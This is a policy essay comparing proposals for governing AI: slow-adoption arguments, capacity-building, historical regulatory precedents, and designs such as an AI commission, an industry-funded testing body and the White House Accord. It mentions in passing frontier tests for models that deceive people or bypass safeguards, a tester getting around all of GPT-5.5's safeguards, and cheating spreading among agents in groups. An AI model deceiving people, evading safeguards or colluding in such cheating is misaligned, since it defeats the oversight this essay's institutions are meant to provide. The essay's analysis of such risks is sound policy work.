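Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, such as the language model, building products with it, and the gradual spread of those products through the economy. Invention can be sudden, but there are limits to how fast the later stages can happen.

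Their historical example is the electric motor. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories had still gained little productivity from electricity. Owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganize the work and train people differently before productivity rose substantially.

They find similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had been predicting an illness that doctors were already treating.

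If adoption is this slow, regulators can respond to each important new use when it appears, as the SEC did after the flash crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain normal wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, partly because agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already require evidence.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also counts against relying on slow adoption. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They take this as evidence that new AI spreads slowly. But Robodebt did its damage with simple averaging, so governments and companies can greatly increase present harms without adopting a frontier model. As a reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points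 out, their argument is no objection to laws against the harms AI causes now.

Slow adoption also doesn't slow attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around a new model, while a criminal can use the model against the hospital the day it is released.

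For such threats, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage wherever an attack comes from. When computer worms began spreading across the internet, software companies released patches faster, tested their code automatically and paid people who reported flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. For biological weapons, they want companies that make custom DNA to screen orders more carefully, which would help whether or not the buyer had used AI.

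They oppose relying on limits on who can have powerful models. Other developers catch up within months, so governments would have to keep extending the restrictions, which would fail if someone leaked the weights. They note that the US government once treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

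The weakness of resilience is that it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and schools, hospitals and power companies to get help with their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on audits and transparency requirements, which have support from people with very different views of AI.

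So their argument supports waiting to restrict AI, but it gives little reason to delay preparing. They want governments to adopt some measures now, including early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and hiring more technical experts.

### The case for building now: keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reach some of the same recommendations from a more alarming starting point. They make four assumptions:

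- AI could bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
- Governments will have to oversee a technology with such serious military uses.
- Building the capacity to do this takes years.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if they have to. The argument about timing depends mostly on the fourth assumption. An agency must recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and obtain suitable legal powers. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably finish too late.

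In the June 2026 order, Commerce acted within a day because it could try to use a power it already had instead of building a new one. But it had much less information than it would have had under a Biden administration proposal, which called for developers of the most advanced models to regularly send Commerce's export bureau their safety test results and details of how they protected model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. With those reports, the officials who restricted Anthropic's models could have compared those models with other companies' models.

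Besides such reports, Winter and Bullock want independent audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and better security for model weights. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also favour "if-then" rules, which companies would have to follow only after a specified event, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. These rules allow a faster response because officials can settle arguments about their contents in advance.

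Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% could justify its cost a thousand times over. This is the least convincing part of their case, and it resembles the longtermist calculation that Loi and colleagues criticize. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise object that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, since there are no comparable past events to count. The argument also can't be used to choose between two measures, because it would justify almost anything. Most of the proposals are cheap enough to defend without this argument.

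A government that gains the capacity to intervene may use it badly, though an agency that is good at testing models is much less dangerous to citizens than one that can seize models. Winter and Bullock accept the risk of misuse and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out any expansion of emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning.

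The larger gap is that the reports they propose would cover frontier models but include little about how employers and governments use ordinary software. Someone could carry out the whole plan and still miss most of the harms that concern Smuha or Allen and colleagues.

Both sides want better public information and expertise, but for different purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to need them for a long series of ordinary problems, while Winter and Bullock want them ready for a possible emergency. The two sides disagree more sharply about model weights. Winter and Bullock want companies to guard the weights closely so that governments keep the option of controlling them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that concentrating powerful models in a few companies would make society more fragile.

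### What the Remote Labor Index shows about speed

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI tests often measure the wrong thing. Passing a bar exam, for instance, is weak evidence that a model can practise law. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something closer to paid work. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

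An AI agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the updated rankings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November, scored 41.3% at its high-effort setting, while three other models scored between about 18% and 21%. The top score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

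Better models account for only part of this improvement. In the July round, a second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. The source of the improvement hardly matters to a regulator, because a company can buy the whole setup, which could do far more in November 2026 than anything on sale a year earlier.

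The index is much weaker evidence about adoption. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that came with all the information needed to complete them, and excluded physical work and work that requires dealing with people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what employees know is not written down, so an agent could do well on these projects and still struggle in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

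At a 41.3% success rate, a client who gave the agent 100 such projects could expect to reject about 59 of them, and would have to find out which. An AI reviewer could not yet safely replace a person, since the automated judges tested in July overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold. Price is another obstacle. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model worthwhile only at its high-effort setting, where it is very expensive.

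Employment figures showed no sudden change in the first half of 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that US unemployment was still below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The same month, they and three colleagues acknowledged in the pair's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence of agents working on some tasks for very long periods with almost no help.

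Both sides can therefore cite evidence. AI capabilities have grown much faster than any agency writes rules, but the economy has changed more slowly than benchmark scores. Adoption won't be equally slow everywhere, though. A hospital must train its staff and satisfy regulators before it changes how it treats patients, while a company that hires freelancers can give its next project to an AI agent. Freelancers could lose much of their income before the loss appeared in national statistics.

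The most dangerous abilities may not depend on adoption. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, the company released a public version with new safeguards. An agency that starts recruiting specialists when such a model appears may not have hired them by the time the public gets access.

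### Biotechnology: dividing a new technology among old agencies

Kreps finds that Congress rarely writes a new law for a new technology, because an existing one often fits. Her main exception is nuclear weapons, for which Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Biotechnology is probably the best example of Congress relying on existing law.

Scientists first moved genes between organisms in the early 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments, and two years later the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for research it funded. Congress considered new laws but passed none. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the products among three existing agencies. The FDA would regulate food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture would regulate crops that might act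 as plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides and certain microbes. Under the framework, regulators were supposed to judge the product, not the process used to make it. IBM's Montgomery would later make a similar argument about AI.

Applying existing law worked well for genetically engineered medicines. In 1982, the FDA approved insulin made by genetically altered bacteria, under the same law as any other drug. The company had to prove that the product was safe and effective before selling it, and the FDA already knew how to judge the evidence.

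It worked less well where the old law applied only by accident. The Department of Agriculture had power over plant pests, and most early modified crops qualified because developers used a bacterium that infects plants to insert the new genes. When developers began using other methods, some crops fell outside the rules. In 2011 the department decided it could not regulate a modified lawn grass under those rules, and in 2016 it said the same of a mushroom edited to resist browning. It adopted a new rule in 2020, but a federal court struck it down in 2024 and the old one returned.

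Splitting responsibility between agencies also left gaps. In 1998 the EPA approved a corn called StarLink for animal feed but not for people, because the agency could not rule out allergic reactions. Keeping the corn out of human food depended on farmers and grain handlers storing it separately. In 2000 a laboratory hired by campaign groups found it in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 products. Government scientists later tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign that the corn was the cause.

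The agencies also had plenty of time to deal with biotechnology. The first genetically modified food, a tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994, about 20 years after the first experiments. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product. The precedent applies best to AI in medical devices or aircraft, which already need approval, and poorly to a general-purpose model, whose developer needs no approval and whose uses can change after release.

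### Consumer finance: an agency created after the damage

Before the 2008 financial crisis, at least seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers. Most of them had another job that they considered more important, such as keeping banks solvent. The FTC could sue mortgage companies that weren't banks, but it couldn't send examiners to inspect them.

In 1994 Congress had told the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending, so a lack of legal power was not the main problem. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, suggested examining the lending companies that banks owned, but the chairman, Alan Greenspan, was unwilling. The Federal Reserve did not issue a broad rule until July 2008, when the housing market was already collapsing.

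Some lenders could also choose their regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it oversaw. Congress later abolished that office. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that governments should have several AI regulators, and ideally let them compete, carries a similar risk. Competition may help by exposing a weak regulator, but it does harm if companies can pick the most lenient one.

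Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. It could start that quickly because it took over powers and staff from existing agencies. By early 2011, about four million families had lost their homes, according to the commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis. The bureau's rule requiring lenders to check whether a borrower could repay a mortgage did not take effect until January 2014.

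The lesson for AI applies most directly to decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Those harms are familiar, and several agencies have some power over them, but addressing their combined effect is no agency's main job. A legislature could probably build a competent body within a few years of a scandal, and could compensate some of the victims, but it would be much harder to make up for the years a qualified applicant had spent out of work.

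### Risk to the whole financial system: nobody's job

In the same crisis, regulation also failed because each financial regulator oversaw its own kind of firm or market, and nobody was responsible for checking whether many firms or markets could fail together.

An early warning came in 1998, when Brooksley Born, who led the agency that regulates futures trading, asked whether it should also regulate private derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all opposed her. Congress temporarily blocked her agency from acting, then passed a law in 2000 that left most of these contracts unregulated. The market then grew about sevenfold by mid-2008.

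The insurance company AIG had used such contracts to promise banks payments if mortgage investments lost value. State regulators supervised its insurance businesses, and the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the parent company. Neither stopped it from promising more than it could pay. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion because its collapse could have brought down other firms.

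In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the main financial regulators meet under the Treasury Secretary. Congress also set up a research office that can demand data from financial firms. The council can place large firms that aren't banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision, and it did this to four firms, starting in July 2013. One of them, the insurer MetLife, persuaded a judge in 2016 to cancel the council's decision, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. By late 2018 none of the four remained under this supervision.

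For many other problems the council can only make recommendations. In 2012 it pressed the SEC to reform money market funds, which investors had rushed to leave during the crisis. The SEC changed its rules in 2014, but investors rushed to withdraw again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

| | Early warning | Main response | First use of the new arrangements | Serious harm before the response |
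|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 1974 | Framework for existing agencies, 1986 | Crop rule, 1987 | None known |
| Consumer finance | 1994 | New bureau, created 2010 | Mortgage rule in force, 2014 | Millions of lost homes |
| Whole financial system | 1998 | New council, 2010 | First firms chosen, 2013 | Global financial crisis |

In both financial cases, the government needed only three or four years to create the institution and start using its main powers. Before that, it had not acted on warnings for more than a decade. Someone with the duty to investigate the warnings and the standing to make others listen would have helped more than a faster legislative process.

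This precedent fits correlated error closely, since many employers relying on one model resemble many banks holding the same kind of mortgage. But the financial regulators already collected extensive data, and they agreed that a collapsing bank was a problem. Agencies for employment, housing and trade have no shared data on who uses which model, and they may disagree about whether they are responsible for correcting identical mistakes by lawful employers. A similar council for AI would first have to solve both problems.

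### What has to exist beforehand

The precedents suggest that governments can leave some work until later. Regulators can write detailed rules for automated lending after they see how lenders use AI, provided someone is measuring the results. But they can't collect those measurements afterwards. If nobody records which employers use which hiring software in 2027, an agency investigating in 2032 won't be able to reconstruct how the software's errors spread.

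Staff also take time to train, and people who have never tested a frontier model will learn slowly during an emergency. But legislators can move quickly once the public is angry, as they did in 2010. It would therefore be sensible to start with data and expertise, then add conditional powers for dangers that would leave no time to legislate, and settle most of the detailed rules later.

None of these examples is very reassuring about harms that nobody can undo. The financial crisis was terrible for millions of people, but it left a functioning government that could pass new laws. There might be no such government after the use of a biological weapon or a permanent loss of control over AI. The better comparison for the most dangerous models may be nuclear power stations, which need a licence before they operate.

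Institutions built early can also weaken before anyone needs them. The consumer bureau has recently lost staff, and judges and later officials left the council's main power over non-bank firms unused. An AI agency created in 2027 for a danger that appeared in 2040 would have to survive at least three presidential elections in which its work might look like a waste of money.

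## What broader institutions have been proposed and what each would fix

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind basically agreed on a plan in which outsiders would test frontier models before release, and an American regulator would set standards, certify companies and limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Legal scholars, political philosophers and the Treasury have proposed other designs, and New York State and the European Union have already created their own institutions. The designs differ in what the institution could order, who would pay for it, who could dismiss its leaders and how much of the economy it would oversee.

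### A single AI commission

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a five-member federal agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission could investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, write rules and impose fines. Courts could review its decisions. It would have 90 days to report on the dangers of AI, perhaps with a secret version for officials, and could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

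The emergency power would provide the authority that the Commerce Department lacked in June 2026, when it tried to use export law instead. Sunstein's commission could have ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models from everyone, under a law written for that purpose.

Sunstein calls his notes tentative, and he is unsure whether the commission should license AI companies and whether those companies should fund it. He also says little about its scope. If Congress limited the commission to overseeing developers, the commission could examine a hiring model but not an employer who used the model badly.

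The AI Control Council that Anton Korinek proposed in his 2021 Brookings article would have a wider scope. It could choose which advanced AI systems to oversee, in government as well as business, based on their size, their computing power or the number of people they affect. A hiring model used by most employers might qualify under the last criterion even if it was much less capable than the leading models. The council could make companies study their systems' effects on different groups, run its own audits and experiments, order changes and publish its findings. It would also direct money to research on keeping AI under its operators' control. As a federal agency, it would presumably depend on Congress for its budget.

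A central agency could easily duplicate other agencies' work, as Engler warned. Under Korinek's rule, the council could only advise unless an effect was new or crossed several fields. This should prevent two regulators from giving a carmaker conflicting orders. But regulators could still argue over whether an effect is new, and the EEOC and the council might each leave a faulty hiring model to the other.

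Sunstein and Korinek both try to avoid delaying useful technology. Sunstein suggests the commission should generally weigh costs and benefits before making a rule. Korinek argues that well-designed rules can help companies by making it clear what to expect and preventing a race in which everyone cuts corners. That argument looks stronger after June 2026, when companies had no published standard to follow.

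Political control is a harder problem. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could fire the head of any new federal AI regulator, as Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Sunstein agrees that Congress probably cannot make the commission independent. He suggests that the president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without good reason, but nobody could enforce the promise. A commission under presidential control might still be an improvement for frontier risks, because the president already controls the Commerce Department, which acted in June with no published standards.

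### A standards body paid for by the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposes a body for frontier models similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that sets and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the SEC.

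At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and all others would be exempt. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

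Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, but its funding and tests were still unclear. In September, Gadinis described the regulator as reporting to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed.

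A legal reason to involve the SEC is that, according to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But Congress gave it that authority to regulate the securities business, so a body that could keep an AI model off the market would probably need a new law.

A regulator that depends on money from the companies it tests has a conflict of interest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when companies selling investments paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA reduces the problem by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the public members can acquire conflicts of their own. Nguyen and colleagues would use only money from outside the industry to fund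 decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would reduce the companies' influence over the standards if someone outside the industry were willing to fund that work.

Two of the proposal's three authors formerly advised on AI at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute. The proposal also describes problems that FINRA never had. The body's findings could be security secrets, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. Developers now decide whether to give outside testers access, one release at a time, so the body would need a guaranteed right to see their models. A single test before release cannot show whether a system is safe if it keeps changing afterwards.

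A 30-day review is short compared with the years the FAA takes to certify a new type of aircraft, but even a short delay matters to companies in a close race. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Hassabis's plan reduces the burden by exempting models below the frontier, and it could cover foreign and open models. But Americans could still download a foreign model that had never passed the tests, so the delay would fall mainly on companies that sell openly in the United States.

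### Audits under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page pact promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

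In early December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

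The auditors' scope is narrow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is what Korinek calls the direct control problem. A recommendation system that kept teenagers online as its designers intended could pass such an audit even if it made them miserable.

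The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells AI assessments. Without a common standard, an AI company could look for a lenient auditor, much as Countrywide moved to a regulator that depended on its fees.

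Supporters can reply that voluntary audits can start within months, without Congress. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

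Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would add the missing standard by following the example of accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write international rules, but it remained little more than a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognize the rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a board whose full-time members had to leave their firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it can veto nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

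Gadinis wants a similar board to write requirements for frontier laboratories, with auditors to check that each laboratory meets them. The president could not fire the board's members. But the accountants took 28 years to become independent of their industry, and they had an established craft to standardize. Nguyen and colleagues find no settled science for assessing frontier models, so an auditor could correctly confirm that a company had run every required test, and the model could still be dangerous because the tests were poor.

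### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, created an Office of AI Transparency within the state's existing Department of Financial Services, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*. Starting January 1, 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

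An office like this can start sooner than a new agency because the department already has lawyers, investigators and a payroll. But the department's main job is to supervise banks and insurers, and regulators can neglect secondary tasks, as several neglected protecting borrowers before 2008. Giving AI its own office reduces that danger, though the department's leaders could still give it too few staff. The president has no power to dismiss the people who run it.

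Companies object to facing different rules in each state. Gadinis notes that California gives large developers 15 days to report serious incidents, so one accident could require two reports on different deadlines. The states could solve the duplicate reporting by agreeing on a single form and deadline. The White House instead wants Congress to override state regulation of AI development, which could leave New York's office with little to do.

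### The European Union's two levels

Under the European Union's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, oversee most AI systems, while the EU's central AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Both rely mainly on public money. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Before selling such a system, a company must assess it and make sure that people can oversee it.

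The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems would cover many of the everyday harms that the American proposals leave out. But in 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but people applying for jobs and loans will wait longer for protection.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the arrangement poorly suited to agents. They describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator who had tested it only at Anthropic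 might well have approved it.

When an agent fails this way, the fault may lie in the model, in the software built around it or in how a business used it. A national authority may know about the business but need the AI Office's help with the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could prevent timely action. They also doubt that governments can afford enough technical experts, and think industry has too much influence over the standards and the voluntary code that put the Act into practice.

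A single European regulator would have its own difficulties, since it would need to understand 27 labour markets and welfare systems. Defenders of existing agencies could also approve of much of the EU's approach, in which national authorities deal with the uses of AI and the AI Office has legal authority over the models themselves. Britain and the United States have no public body with that authority.

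### A council and a register

A council could look for risks that cross sectors without regulating any company directly. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, is the closest model. Allen and colleagues want a free-standing AI body to help all agencies evaluate AI consistently, and they cite two coordinating councils that President Biden set up by executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked that order, so a council that needs to last should be authorized by statute.

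Such a council would need little money beyond the cost of collecting data, and it would duplicate little because its members would be the heads of existing agencies. But the president could fire most of them, and they might be reluctant to criticize one another. Like the financial council, it would mostly make recommendations, though Congress could require each agency to respond publicly within a fixed time, which would at least make inaction visible.

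The council would also need evidence from each field. In her testimony on openparliament.ca, Gillian Hadfield wanted every regulator to conduct studies, on subjects such as the reliability of financial markets and trust in the courts. The council could collect these studies and then look for effects that spread from one field to another.

Hadfield also favours registering models and agents. In a simple version, developers would register each large model with the government, and companies would register the agents they use. A fee could cover the cost. Officials could then find out which hiring products shared a model, or who was responsible for an agent that had broken into a computer, though registering a model would not make it safe. Small firms would face extra paperwork, so the government might exempt minor uses. It would also have to protect trade secrets. Criminals would not register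 their agents, but banks and websites could refuse to deal with unregistered ones.

### Reforms of democratic power and income

Allen and colleagues would let their AI body license laboratories that expect to develop new capabilities. They also want the Department of Energy to have publicly owned computers, so that the government could test models without relying on AI companies. Makers of low-risk apps could apply to an industry-supported board for a safety certificate, and the AI body would audit the certified apps.

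They argue, however, that moving power from technology executives to government agencies achieves little unless the agencies answer to the public. They therefore recommend ranked-choice or approval voting, non-partisan primaries, better civic education and online tools that let citizens help shape policy. They also want the government to fund useful research that companies would not find profitable, and workers to share economic power with the owners of capital.

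Ranked-choice voting is indirectly relevant to hiring software because legislators would have to respond to a shift of income, and the voting system can affect whom they listen to. According to the Straits Times article, AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million.

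Allen and colleagues' plan is much more specific about elections than about how workers and owners should share income. Its effects would also be slow and hard to predict. Voters under a new electoral system could elect representatives who wanted less AI regulation, and Allen and colleagues would presumably have to accept that result as democratic.

### Comparing the designs

To reduce a harm, an institution has to notice it and have the power to act on it. In the table, "notice" means the design would give someone the information needed to detect the harm, and "correct" means it would give someone the power to reduce it. The ratings assume adequate staff and count only direct effects. The first row assumes the commission has the wide scope Korinek wanted, and the last row covers only the reforms of democracy and income.

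| Design | More decisions than anyone can review | The same mistake in many places | Nobody left to make an exception | Systems that affect one another | Income and bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission | Notice | Both | Notice | Both | Notice |
| Industry-funded standards body | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| White House Accord audits | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
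| New York's office | Neither | Neither | Neither | Notice, if serious | Neither |
| EU arrangement | Both | Correct | Both | Notice | Neither |
| Cross-sector council | Notice | Notice | Neither | Notice | Notice |
| Register of models and agents | Neither | Notice | Neither | Notice | Neither |
| Democratic and income reforms | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Correct |

AI systems can make more decisions about jobs or loans than anyone can review. A commission could check a sample, but under Korinek's rule it could only advise the agency already responsible. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, national authorities there will be able to examine recruitment and credit systems and make companies fix them. A council could compare error rates reported by different agencies but couldn't order anyone to reopen cases. The standards body, the accord's auditors, New York's office and a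 register would deal with models, agents or serious accidents, not ordinary decisions.

**The same mistake in many places.** Employers whose hiring products share a model may all reject the same applicants. A commission could treat this as a new effect and order a change, a power no existing agency clearly has. EU authorities could make a software company correct a faulty product, but they assess products separately, and nobody has to count the applicants rejected everywhere. A council could count them if agencies shared their data. A register could reveal the common model if employers also recorded which products they used. The standards body and the accord's auditors would examine the models, but for other faults. New York's office would learn about the problem only through an incident report, and biased or mistaken hiring is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident.

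The EU's rules on human oversight most directly address the risk that nobody will be left to make an exception when software makes decisions, although Gardhouse and colleagues think they fit badly with agents designed to work largely without people. A commission could discover that a company offered no human appeal, but it would usually have to leave the remedy to another agency. The other regulatory designs would miss the problem. A council would look for patterns across sectors rather than at how one benefits office treats its claimants, and a register would record who made the software but not whether officials could overrule it. Frontier tests, company audits and incident reports don't cover the problem either. If the law allows no exceptions, as in the Dutch childcare affair, none of these bodies could add one.

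**Systems that affect one another.** Korinek designed his council to intervene in effects that cross fields, and it could spot a loop between hiring and policing. The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models, so it might notice such an effect, but divided responsibility would make it hard to respond. A register could help investigators trace the agents involved. New York's office would hear about the worst accidents. The accord's auditors would probably miss these harms, which can occur even when every system works as its designers intended. Hassabis's standards body would test agents for deception, but tests of single agents can miss cheating that spreads through a group, as in Vaid's experiments. It would rate higher if it tested agents in groups.

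**Income and bargaining power.** A commission could make companies study how their systems affect workers, and a council could combine labour and competition statistics, but neither could raise taxes or change labour law. A register might show how many companies depended on one developer, but not how pay had changed. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's Act does too little to spread the benefits of AI agents fairly. Hassabis leaves economic questions to society as a whole, and neither the accord nor New York's law gives anyone responsibility for them. Only Allen and colleagues propose to change how workers and owners share power. Better voting systems would help with the other four harms only if legislators later passed new laws.

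### Whether frontier tests would reduce everyday harms

A body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities would not address most of the everyday harms. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the systems in the Michigan, Australian and Dutch welfare cases were all far below it. A frontier model used for hiring could pass every test for hacking, biological weapons and deception and still reject the same qualified people at every company that used it.

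The White House has set similar priorities. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a study of AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third could include some ordinary failures, but the study has no area specifically for jobs, discrimination or the division of income.

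Frontier testing could still help indirectly. If testers found and fixed a fault in a model, everyone who used it would benefit. Gadinis notes that an outside tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a way around all the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. A testing body would also train specialists whom the EEOC or a bank regulator could consult. But other agencies would have to send those specialists requests, and the specialists would need time to answer them. None of the plans for a frontier body guarantees either.

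Nguyen and colleagues argue that a narrow mandate could undermine the body, because the public would not trust an institution that "measures only what companies and security agencies fear" while neglecting jobs, privacy and inequality. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, which the Straits Times article cites, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. This supports the idea that the public is uneasy, but it does not show whether people would distrust a competent body that dealt only with weapons and hacking.

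There is a good argument for keeping the body's remit narrow. The FAA does not deal with unemployment among pilots, and people do not distrust it for that. Experts on biological weapons have no special knowledge of wages, and a body that had to judge a model's effect on inequality before release might delay useful products for months without reaching an answer. It would also be making political choices that belong to elected legislators.

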